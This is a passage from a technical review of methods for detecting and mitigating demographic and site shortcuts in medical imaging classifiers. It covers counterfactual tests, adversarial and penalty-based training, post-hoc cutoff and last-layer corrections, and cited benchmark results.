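On PAPILA, fine-tuning left the AUROC almost unchanged but made the scores depend much more on age, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed the change. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUROC substantially, and the improvement held on age-matched eyes. ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes, compared with 420 in PAPILA, and a weaker link between age and glaucoma. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Because fine-tuning can change what a model relies on, developers should repeat any test for shortcuts afterwards.

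### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test compares a model's prediction for a person with its prediction for the same person after only the attribute has changed. In a biography, a researcher can make this change by swapping "she" and "he". Researchers don't have a scan of the same patient with only the attribute changed, so they have to estimate that scan or the features it would produce.

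Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, trained a model to detect Parkinson's disease using brain MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. They used a second model, based on assumed causal relationships, to estimate what the features in the first model's next-to-last layer would be without information about the site or the person's sex.

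Removing the site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, so recognising where a scan came from had provided more than a third of the model's performance above chance. Removing sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004, and the researchers conclude that the model did not use sex as a shortcut. The small change shows that sex contributed almost nothing to the ranking of patients, but sex could still affect errors at a fixed cutoff.

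In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) generate the missing image. Their generator, RadCF, first infers patient-specific details from the real X-ray. It then changes one attribute, such as sex, age or the direction of the X-ray beam, and rebuilds the image with the other details held fixed.

They tested the method on the view, which is the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff often X-ray very ill patients lying down, from front to back, and others standing, from back to front, so a model can use the view as a shortcut for detecting disease. They trained ten models to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which they had planted increasingly strong links between view and fluid. When they changed the view in each test image, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted link to 47% with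 the strongest. On real images, the ten models' AUROCs all stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so the ordinary test score was a poor indicator of how much a model relied on the view.

The 11% is an important baseline because imperfect images probably cause some of these changes. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, another classifier gave the original label for fluid in only 73% of images after RadCF changed the view, and in 81% after it changed the sex. That classifier makes mistakes, but RadCF may also be altering signs of disease along with the attribute. If so, even a model that ignored the view would change some of its predictions.

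Counterfactuals are harder to define for sex and age than for X-ray view. Petersen and colleagues ask what should stay fixed when a woman's X-ray is changed into a man's, and there is no agreed answer. Xing and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the attributes and the image, which they acknowledge is probably false in real data. A significance test, such as the one in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), can assess whether predictions depend on the attribute across a whole dataset, but its result is only as reliable as the counterfactuals it uses.

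### Locating the shortcut in the image

If a model relies on sex, developers can use OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, to investigate which parts of the image it uses. OSCAR compares three networks: the disease model being tested for a shortcut, a baseline model trained on balanced data to predict the same disease, and a model that predicts sex.

For each network and test image, a standard technique maps how much each part of the image influenced the prediction. The researchers divide the maps into regions, rank the regions by importance and take each region's median rank over all the images. A partial correlation then measures how similarly the disease network under test and the sex network rank the regions, after allowing for what both share with the baseline.

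On chest X-rays from the most skewed training set, this correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain MRI scans. When the researchers gradually added images that broke the link between sex and fluid, the correlation on chest X-rays fell to around zero. The probe's score changed much less for one of the two designs, so the maps indicated reliance better for that design.

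In the maps for the CelebA hair-colour task, the regions that contributed most were often in the lower part of the face, while on chest X-rays they were spread over much of the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. Such a diffuse shortcut would be hard to remove by cropping.

OSCAR's evidence is correlational. Two networks can use the same region for different reasons, and the maps may misrepresent what a network uses. The images must also be aligned so that each region covers the same anatomy in every patient. Achara and colleagues calculate p-values by shuffling the regions, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance, so these p-values may overstate how certain the agreement is.

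### Choosing a test

A developer can start with a probe and the two score-based measures, which take little effort to run, and then use a more demanding test for any attribute the model appears to rely on.

| Test | What it needs | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Features and attribute labels | The model encodes the attribute | The model may not use what it encodes, and a weak probe can miss an attribute |
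| Many detectors (ShortKit-ML) | Features, disease labels and attribute labels | Several methods find traces of the attribute | Some detectors always raise an alarm, and most measure encoding |
| Shortcut testing (ShorT) | Training data and dozens of retrained models | Fairness changes with the strength of encoding | Weaker models can look fairer, and significance depends on the number of models |
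| Matched erasure | Features, age, sex and enough matched pairs | The value of age and sex comes from their link to the diagnosis in the data | It can miss a subtle overlap, and matching on age alone can hide reliance on sex |
| Score-based measures | Risk scores, ages and diagnoses | Scores depend on age | An overlap can produce the same pattern |
| Counterfactual features or images | A generative model and causal assumptions | Predictions or performance change when the attribute changes | The change may also alter signs of disease |
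| Region comparison (OSCAR) | Three trained networks and aligned images | The disease and sex networks use similar regions | Networks can use the same region for different reasons |

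## Training methods that discourage a shortcut

If tests show that a model relies on an attribute in a way its developers have ruled out, they can retrain it with a penalty on features linked to that attribute. Unlike balancing, which changes how much each patient counts in training, the penalty acts on the model's internal features. Training requires each patient's age or sex, but the finished model needs only the scan.

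### Adversarial training

An adversarially trained model has two outputs that share the same internal features, z. One predicts the disease, and the other, called the adversary, predicts an attribute such as sex. Training adjusts the adversary to predict sex as accurately as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the shared layers to detect the disease and to make the adversary fail. The shared layers therefore minimise

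L_disease − λ × L_sex

Each L is the average loss of one output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign makes the total fall when the adversary's errors grow. Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the shared features and the adversary. The layer passes the features to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the adjustments that come back. Brown and colleagues used the same reversal in their shortcut test.

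If training succeeds completely, even the best possible adversary can only guess a person's sex, so the features have the same distribution in men and women. But an adversary can also fail because it is too weak or badly trained. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested several methods for removing group information and found that most of the well-known ones left much of it in the features.

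Removing all information about the attribute can also do harm. In the old/young example, 44% of the old patients and 26% of the young have the finding on their scans, because more of the old patients are ill. An adversary given only the finding could predict the age group correctly 59% of the time. To prevent this, the shared layers would have to discard evidence of disease.

### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

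The class-conditional form of adversarial training avoids this problem by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. Developers can train one adversary on ill patients and another on healthy ones, so that the shared layers minimise

L_disease − λ × (L_sex among the ill + L_sex among the healthy)

In the old/young example, the finding appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients in both age groups. Neither adversary could use it to predict age, so the model could keep it. A direct sign of ageing would still let both adversaries predict age, so training would remove it.

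Parikh and colleagues show how the two forms relate to fairness criteria. Removing all group information makes P(z | a) = P(z) for every group a, which leads to demographic parity. The class-conditional form requires P(z | y, a) = P(z | y), which leads to equalized odds because the model computes its scores from z alone. Unlike the first condition, this condition still holds if the disease becomes more common in one group, provided that the disease looks the same as before.

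They tested both forms on five tabular datasets and on CheXpert. The difference is clear in the results for Adult, a collection of census records used to predict income.

| Measure | Standard training | Plain removal | Class-conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gap in equalized odds | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Plain removal made the error rates less equal. Class-conditional removal nearly equalised them but worsened calibration, as expected given that the two criteria conflict. On a dataset about crime in US communities, however, class-conditional removal widened the gap in equalized odds from 0.20 to 0.28.

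Class-conditional removal can also hide differences in severity. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease later in women, so ill women are sicker on average than ill men. The method forces both groups to have the same distribution of features, so a woman with severe disease may get the same features as a man with moderate disease.

### Splitting the features in two

Another approach gives the attribute its own place in the model. The network divides its features into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for the attribute, z₂. Each part has its own output, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between them:

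½ × (L_disease + L_attribute) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared three choices for the measure D.

Distance correlation compares the distances between patients. For each pair of patients in a training batch, the program calculates how far apart they are in z₁ and how far apart they are in z₂. If pairs that are close in one part also tend to be close in the other, the parts are related. With N patients, and with A and B as the two tables of distances after centring,

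dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(sum of all Aᵢⱼ × Bᵢⱼ / N²)

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂))

In the full population, distance correlation is zero only if the two parts are independent.

Mutual information, which G-AUDIT uses to score attributes, is also zero only under independence. It is hard to calculate for continuous features, so a method called MINE trains an extra network, T, to estimate it. T learns to give high scores to real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same patient, and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate is the highest value T can reach of

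average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

If T cannot tell real pairs from shuffled ones, the estimate is zero.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of points, P and Q, differ in distribution:

MMD² = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

Müller and Berens apply it to the values of z₁ and z₂. This is a questionable measure of dependence, because two parts can have the same distribution and still be closely related. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, the discrepancy would be zero, even though either part could be predicted perfectly from the other.

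### A penalty derived from a causal diagram

Makar and colleagues use MMD differently, to compare the features of patients with and without the attribute. They derive their penalty from a causal diagram, shown here for pneumonia and sex:

pneumonia → signs of pneumonia → image ← sex

They assume that pneumonia and sex are also correlated in the training data, for instance because of how a hospital selected its patients, but that neither causes the other. They also assume that the image fully reveals the signs of pneumonia, and that every combination of sex and diagnosis occurs in the data.

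If sex and pneumonia were unrelated in a population, the signs of pneumonia would carry no information about sex, and the best possible model would use only those signs. Requiring the model's features to have the same distribution in men and women would not reduce its accuracy. In the actual training data, the same requirement would reduce accuracy, because signs of pneumonia are more common in the sex with more pneumonia.

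The method therefore begins by weighting the patients to imitate the imagined population, as in ordinary reweighting. Training then minimises

sum of uᵢ × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α × MMD²(features of women, features of men)

Here uᵢ is the weight of patient i, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the MMD also uses the weights. In the old/young example, weighting makes the finding equally common in both age groups, at 35%, so the penalty no longer discourages the model from using it.

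The weights alone would be enough if data were unlimited. When data is limited, large weights on a few patients make the result unstable, and the penalty reduces this instability. But a model can overfit the penalty, so Makar and colleagues discard any model whose MMD on held-out data is significantly above zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

They tested the method on CheXpert images showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

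| Method | Test data with the same link | Test data with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Class-conditional penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The improvement from 0.62 to 0.75 probably overstates the benefit of removing the shortcut. Standard training did poorly even on data with the same link, where a shortcut should help, and its results varied a lot between runs. Weights alone are a fairer comparison, and the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. The class-conditional penalty also fits the causal diagram, but Makar and colleagues suspect it is hard to estimate, because splitting a small training batch by diagnosis leaves few patients to compare.

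This version handles one known yes/no attribute. Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, extend it to several attributes of any type and add a way to choose them. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Hospital records may include the camera, the patient's sex, income and other illnesses, but only some of these affect the photograph. The method keeps an attribute if statistical tests show that it is related to the diagnosis when the other attributes are held fixed, and to the image when the diagnosis and the other attributes are held fixed. The camera could pass both tests. Income might be linked to the diagnosis only because richer patients have access to better cameras, in which case it would fail the first test, which holds the camera fixed.

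Neither version fits age well, because both assume that the attribute does not cause the disease.

### The Müller and Berens benchmark

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training, the three dependence penalties and simple rebalancing on three tasks. The first was detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with sex as the shortcut. The other two tasks had easier shortcuts. One was detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with a filter that imitated scanner noise as the shortcut. The other was telling low handwritten digits from high ones, with stroke thickness as the shortcut.

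In every training set, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images, while each label and each shortcut value made up about half of the data. Rebalancing meant sampling images with the rare combinations of shortcut and label more often. The researchers trained each model five times on different parts of the data. They tested it on images where the shortcut and label were unrelated, and on images where the link was reversed, so that 95% came from the combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUROC.

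| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed | Digits, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
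| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On the reversed X-rays, standard training did slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone recovered almost all of the lost performance. Adding the best penalties raised the score by only 0.01, much less than the variation between runs. Combining the two methods helped more on the eye scans, where adding a distance correlation penalty to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent.

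Distance correlation did little on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because the penalty conflicted with the rest of the training. Sex and fluid were so closely linked in the data that two parts of the model could not both predict their own labels well and be independent of each other. Rebalancing removes this conflict. The conflict can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same conflict applied to mutual information, which still reached 0.85 on its own. Training with mutual information also took much longer, at 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 14 for distance correlation alone and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

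The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could predict patients' sex from the disease part of the features, using balanced test data where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right for 85% of images after standard training, 67% after rebalancing, 69% after adversarial training, 54% after distance correlation with rebalancing, and 52% after the mutual information penalty. Sex was still fairly easy to predict after rebalancing, yet AUROC on the reversed X-rays was as good as with methods that hid sex almost completely. Here again, how easily sex can be predicted from a model's features is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

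The design may have made the shortcut easier to learn. Each part of the model consisted of only two numbers, and every network except the adversarial ones, including the one with standard training, was also trained to predict sex from its second part. An ordinary disease model has many more features and is not trained to predict sex.

### What an artificial 95% tie can show

When labels are evenly divided, a 95% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. The strongest correlations with age and sex that Jabbour and colleagues measured in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert would correspond to matches of only about 62% and 54%.

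The benchmark can therefore show which methods stop a network from using a strong, known shortcut, but not how much they would improve a model trained on an ordinary hospital's X-rays. Müller and Berens also varied how often the attribute and the label matched in the training data, always testing on reversed data. On the digits, no method helped substantially until the match exceeded 85%, and on the eye scans the benefit appeared at about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but even a 70% match is a correlation of 0.40. The reversed test is also extreme, since few hospitals would have an equally strong link between sex and fluid in the opposite direction.

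Very strong ties do occur when researchers combine data from different sources. Müller and Berens cite work by DeGrave and colleagues on a COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. The benchmark is more relevant to such data, but they may contain several shortcuts at once, including text markers and image borders, and a model that can no longer use one may switch to another. The benchmark included only one shortcut per task, and the researchers knew what it was.

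### Weakening the link between age and difficulty

Kurian and colleagues found that a model's error followed a nearly linear trend with age early in training, and they designed a penalty to flatten that trend. Because age carries real medical information, the penalty does not require the model to ignore it.

They define the difficulty of patient i as the distance between the predicted risk and the true label, gᵢ = |pᵢ − yᵢ|. For ill and healthy patients separately, they fit a line:

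gᵢ ≈ α + β × ageᵢ

The slope β shows how quickly errors rise or fall with age. In each training batch, the method adds the squared slopes to the usual loss:

L_disease + λ × (C_ill × β_ill² + C_healthy × β_healthy²)

C is larger when the patients in the batch vary more in age, because a slope estimated from patients of similar age is unreliable. Patients far from the general trend, perhaps because of a wrong label, count for less in the estimate.

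The researchers tested the method on detecting an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert. They also sampled patients so that the ages in the training and test data differed by increasing amounts. The table shows the percentage change in the odds of a flag per decade of age, averaged over ill and healthy patients, where lower is better. "Just train twice" gives more weight to patients whom a first model misclassified.

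| Method | Enlarged heart, no age shift | Enlarged heart, largest shift | Fluid, no age shift | Fluid, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2 | 32.3 | 17.6 | 18.2 |
| Batches with even ages | 30.9 | 38.0 | 12.3 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial training | 21.7 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Group DRO | 21.3 | 35.9 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Just train twice | 24.2 | 30.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Slope penalty | 17.7 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 |

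Adversarial training lost nearly all of its benefit under the largest shift, but the slope penalty kept much of its benefit. The penalty also lowered the AUROC by an average of only 0.34 percentage points for an enlarged heart and 0.15 for fluid, compared with 2.76 and 3.62 for "just train twice". Most of the benefit seems to come from the slope penalty itself, since removing the method's other parts weakened the results only slightly. For an enlarged heart, the average change per decade rose from 20.8% to 22.8% without the adjustment for age variety, and to 21.3% without the weights for unusual patients.

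The method still restricts the use of age more than its description suggests. In the old/young example, it would penalize the model that uses age, even though that model's risks are perfectly calibrated, because its errors for ill patients are larger among the young. The model that ignores age would incur no penalty because its average error is the same at both ages. Requiring a flat line is in effect a mild form of equalized odds, which suits a team that has chosen that criterion. A team that wants accurate risks at every age would also need to check calibration, since Kurian and colleagues report only error rates and AUROC.

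### Penalties that suppress the wrong features

Developers also use general penalties on a model's weights, and these penalties need no attribute labels. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to reduce many of them to zero, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares and shrinks them all. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that both can fail when a shortcut is correlated with real causes that nobody has labelled.

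An example with two features shows why. Let u be a real sign of disease and s a shortcut, each coded as +1 or −1. In the training data, s always equals u, and the correct score is 2u. The model computes a × u + b × s, so any weights a and b that add up to 2 fit the training data perfectly. At another hospital, the shortcut always has the opposite value, s = −u.

| Weights a and b | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Score at the other hospital |
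|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 2u (correct) |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 (no information) |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 | −2u (reversed) |

For a given total weight, the L2 penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so half the total stays on the shortcut. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights on the real sign and the shortcut equally. For example, if training minimises the squared error plus 0.5 times the L2 penalty, both weights shrink to 0.8.

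Hong and colleagues use this case to show that L1 can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. Without a penalty, training might divide the weight equally, but with L1 the weight can end up entirely on the shortcut. All three rows have the same L1 penalty, so a small advantage is enough to decide between them. If the shortcut's values were 10% larger, a weight of 1.82 on the shortcut would have the same effect as a weight of 2 on the real sign, and the penalty would be lowest with all the weight on the shortcut. Putting all features on the same scale removes that advantage, but L1 may still shift the weight to one shortcut that can replace several real signs.

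This happened in their artificial data, where L1 put all the weight on a shortcut that was a proxy for two unlabelled causes. The penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with causes that the researchers had labelled and left unpenalised, but in a small neural network they failed even then.

The researchers adapted causal effect regularisation, a method by Kumar and colleagues, as a weighted L2 penalty. With a linear model, it succeeded in all three artificial settings, but the researchers had specified that the shortcut had almost no effect on the outcome, which a developer usually doesn't know. On real sentences, where the task was to spot contradictions and the shortcut was negative words such as "not", penalties strong enough to remove the shortcut also made the predictions worse.

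These results concern general penalties on weights and may not apply to adversarial training or the penalty of Makar and colleagues, which use attribute labels to identify what to remove. Those two methods can still remove evidence of disease if it is entangled with the attribute.

### When removing group information can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether removing group information can improve a model's predictions. As in *No Fair Lunch*, they divide the image into disease features, X_Z, and attribute features, X_A. Their two main assumptions are that a well-trained standard model uses exactly the information that helps to predict the label in its training data, and that a model without group information can use only X_Z.

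They then define two goals. Removal is effective if it takes out group information that standard training would have kept. It is harmless if the remaining features contain everything in the image that helps predict the label in the test data.

Removing group information is effective only if the standard model kept that information. By the first assumption, the model keeps it only if X_A helps to predict the label in the training data even when X_Z is known. Removal is harmless only if X_A doesn't help to predict the label in the test data once X_Z is known. These conditions can't both hold if the training and test data have the same distribution, so removal can be both effective and harmless only if the link between the attribute and the label changes between training and use.

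The proof applies to any kind of network, but only under the first assumption. Jones and colleagues note that a model with too little data might use useless group information, and that removing it could then help even if the distribution does not change. They doubt this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

Their experiments used chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They created each kind of disparity in one group by altering the data for half of its diseased patients. For a prevalence disparity they removed these patients, for a presentation disparity they made the images less sharp, and for an annotation disparity they relabelled the patients as healthy. They compared standard training with plain and class-conditional adversarial training across 660 training runs.

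When the training and test data had the same distribution, plain adversarial training never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and sometimes reduced it. When the researchers trained on altered data and tested on unaltered data, it improved accuracy for the group with blurred images under presentation disparities, but only where a network could easily identify the group from the image. It helped little with the other two disparities. Where the group was hard to identify, removing group information substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the signs of disease and group membership were harder to separate. Class-conditional adversarial training showed the same trends.

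### Studies in which removal did help

The benchmark by Müller and Berens and the pneumonia experiment by Makar and colleagues both found clear benefits. Neither contradicts the proof, because both changed the link between sex and disease between training and testing. They also used much stronger links than Jones and colleagues, who halved the odds of disease in one group by dropping half of its diseased patients. In the pneumonia experiment, the odds of disease were 81 times as high in women as in men, and in the benchmark the corresponding figure was 361. A standard model's performance suffers more when it relies on such a strong link, so a correction can recover more. The best results in both studies also came from methods that combined a penalty with reweighting or rebalancing, although the mutual information method did equally well without that step. Jones and colleagues tested adversarial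 training without rebalancing, and that method was among the weaker ones on the benchmark's X-rays.

Makar and colleagues also found evidence that removal can help when the training data contain no shortcut. They trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background was unrelated to the kind of bird. Penalising information about the background still improved performance, including on test images from the same distribution as the training images. They attribute this to the penalty excluding many useless prediction rules, so that the network needs fewer examples to find a good one. Jones and colleagues allow for this exception when datasets are small, as medical datasets often are.

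*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) is a more direct challenge because it improved fairness on CheXpert without deliberately changing the link between training and testing. The network has separate outputs for disease and for age, sex and ethnicity. Training penalises correlation between the two sets of features within each diagnosis and adds a distance correlation penalty. It also pulls together the features of patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar signs of it.

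They averaged the results over four labels, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and compared eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity.

| Method | AUROC | Gap in equalized odds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.838 | 15.4 |
| Resampling | 0.831 | 14.3 |
| Group DRO | 0.821 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 0.818 | 15.7 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.834 | 10.9 |

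The method reduced the gap by almost a third and lowered the AUROC slightly, while adversarial training lowered the AUROC without reducing the gap. The smaller gap is compatible with the proof, which concerns how well a model predicts rather than how equal its errors are. The slight fall in AUROC is what the proof would suggest. These averages don't show whether the worst-off group did better or the best-off group did worse.

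A small network could still predict sex from the disease features with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after standard training, so the method did not work mainly by hiding the attributes. Without the step that pulls similar patients together, the gap was 14.3 points, only about one point smaller than with standard training. Parikh and colleagues suspect that removal methods succeeded in earlier work because they had not removed the group information completely.

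## Correcting a model after training

Retraining a model with a penalty requires its training data, its internal weights and a lot of computing power. A hospital that has bought a model usually has none of these, and few developers have the resources to retrain a large pretrained network. Some corrections require less. Moving the cutoff requires only the risk scores, replacing the last layer or editing the features requires access to the features, and fine-tuning requires access to some of the weights.

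### Moving the cutoff

In the old/young example, the age-reading model missed all 100 ill young patients at a cutoff of 0.5, because it gave even those with the finding a risk of only 0.31. At a cutoff of 0.3, it flags everyone with the finding, so it detects 80% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy patients in both age groups. Accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, and the number of patients to follow up rises from 440 to 700.

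A hospital may not have the staff for 260 extra patients. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates corrections to commercial systems that flag students for extra help, and it rules out fairness gains that depend on flagging many more people.

One cutoff is enough here only because old patients without the finding have a lower risk than young patients with it. If the disease affected 70% of the old, old patients without the finding would have a risk of 0.37, higher than the 0.31 of young patients with it. Any shared cutoff low enough to flag the young patients with the finding would then flag every old patient too. The hospital would need separate cutoffs, such as 0.5 for the old and 0.3 for the young.

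Real models often show this pattern, scoring one group higher overall but ranking people equally well within each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. No model's AUROC differed significantly by race at either hospital. But at a shared cutoff, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6. The same pattern appeared even with an image network whose weights were random, so a better pretrained network would probably not remove it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cutoff for each group before retraining, although they did not test any correction.

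Software can search for a separate cutoff for each group that equalises error rates while losing as little accuracy as possible. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, notes that equalising the rates exactly may require randomised decisions. For example, if one cutoff detects 70% of the ill patients in a group and the next detects 90%, the software can reach 80% by choosing between the two at random for each patient.

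The main ethical objection to separate cutoffs is that they treat people with the same risk differently. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) classes them as a method that mainly serves group fairness. With cutoffs of 0.5 for old patients and 0.3 for young ones, a young patient with a risk of 35% gets a follow-up and an old patient with the same risk does not. This is hard to defend if both risks are accurate and both patients would benefit equally, but easier if the scores are wrong for one group. At the second hospital in the example, young patients with a score of 31% have an actual risk of 57%, so a lower cutoff for them corrects an error.

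Separate cutoffs for different groups can be challenged legally because they openly use a sensitive attribute in a decision about a person. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In medicine, whether separate cutoffs are legal depends on the country and the attribute, and a medical reason is easier to give for age or sex than for race. Hospitals can sometimes avoid the problem by basing cutoffs on a technical attribute instead. Lotter, cited by Lotfinia and colleagues, reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate cutoff for each X-ray view.

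To choose cutoffs, a hospital needs scores, diagnoses and the relevant attribute for a sample of its own patients. The choice is unreliable when a group is small. If a cutoff catches 16 of 20 ill young patients, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A bad choice would show up as unequal error rates in the next sample of patients. No cutoff can help if the model does a poor job of ranking ill patients above healthy ones within a group.

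### Retraining only the last layer

A model may have learned good signs of disease but give too much weight to a shortcut in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a simple remedy called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way, or take an existing one, and discard its last layer.
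2. Collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from each combination of label and shortcut.
3. Train a new last layer on this set, with an L1 penalty that removes unhelpful features.

One test of the idea used pictures of land and water birds, with backgrounds that matched the bird in 95% of the training images. The network's accuracy on its worst group was 74%, but it rose to 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, and it did so even when the background matched the bird in every training image. The method can fail when the match is perfect and the real feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

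On the CelebA hair-colour task, replacing the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%, similar to the accuracy with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

The evidence from medical images is less clear. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used skin photographs. In the training set, 46% of the harmless lesions and none of the cancers had a coloured patch beside them. They pasted patches onto some of the cancers used for retraining and testing, and retrained the last layer on balanced data drawn from only 240 images.

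| Lesions | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65% | 99% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Harmless, real patch | 100% | 96% |

The new layer detected many more cancers but raised more false alarms. The patch may not explain much of this change, because the original model missed about as many cancers without a patch as with one. Harmless lesions outnumbered cancers by more than seven to one in the original training data, so retraining on equal numbers may have worked partly like lowering the cutoff. The very high accuracy on cancers with patches may also be misleading, because the new layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Le and colleagues found that some of the features it kept responded to both lesions and patches, and changing the weights cannot separate the two within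 a single feature.

Newer versions do not need labels for the shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for patterns in the features that lead the model to give the same answer for images of different classes, such as ill patients and healthy patients it wrongly calls ill. It then trains a new last layer to predict the label well from the full features but badly from those patterns alone. The method needs images the model was not trained on. On the bird pictures, reusing the training data hardly helped, because the model already classified most of it correctly.

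On CheXpert, where the task was to tell X-rays with any abnormality from those without, ShortcutProbe raised accuracy in the worst-performing group defined by race and sex from 22.0% to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. Deep feature reweighting reached 72.7% in the worst-performing group when Zheng and colleagues gave it the diagnoses but not race or sex. Most of the gain therefore did not require finding a demographic shortcut, and some of it might be achievable by moving the cutoff for classifying an X-ray as abnormal.

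*From Detection to Mitigation* tried several other classifiers in place of the last layer of a chest X-ray model. A combination of many decision trees gave the best balance of performance and fairness. A simple linear layer reduced the gaps between sexes and age groups but was less effective for race. The study measured gaps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher where disease is more common. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of X-rays from Black patients and 11.5% of those from White patients, so part of the racial gap may reflect this difference in prevalence.

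The basic method requires the model's features and a small set of new images labeled with diagnosis and attribute, including every combination of the two. The developer can check whether the new layer has done more than shift the cutoff by comparing it with the original model, with cutoffs set so that both flag the same total number of images. If the new layer is no better for the group with the worst performance, it has probably not removed a shortcut.

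### Erasing an attribute from the features

Sharma removed the directions for age and sex from a model's features to test for a shortcut, and developers can do the same as a remedy. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing an attribute while changing the features as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

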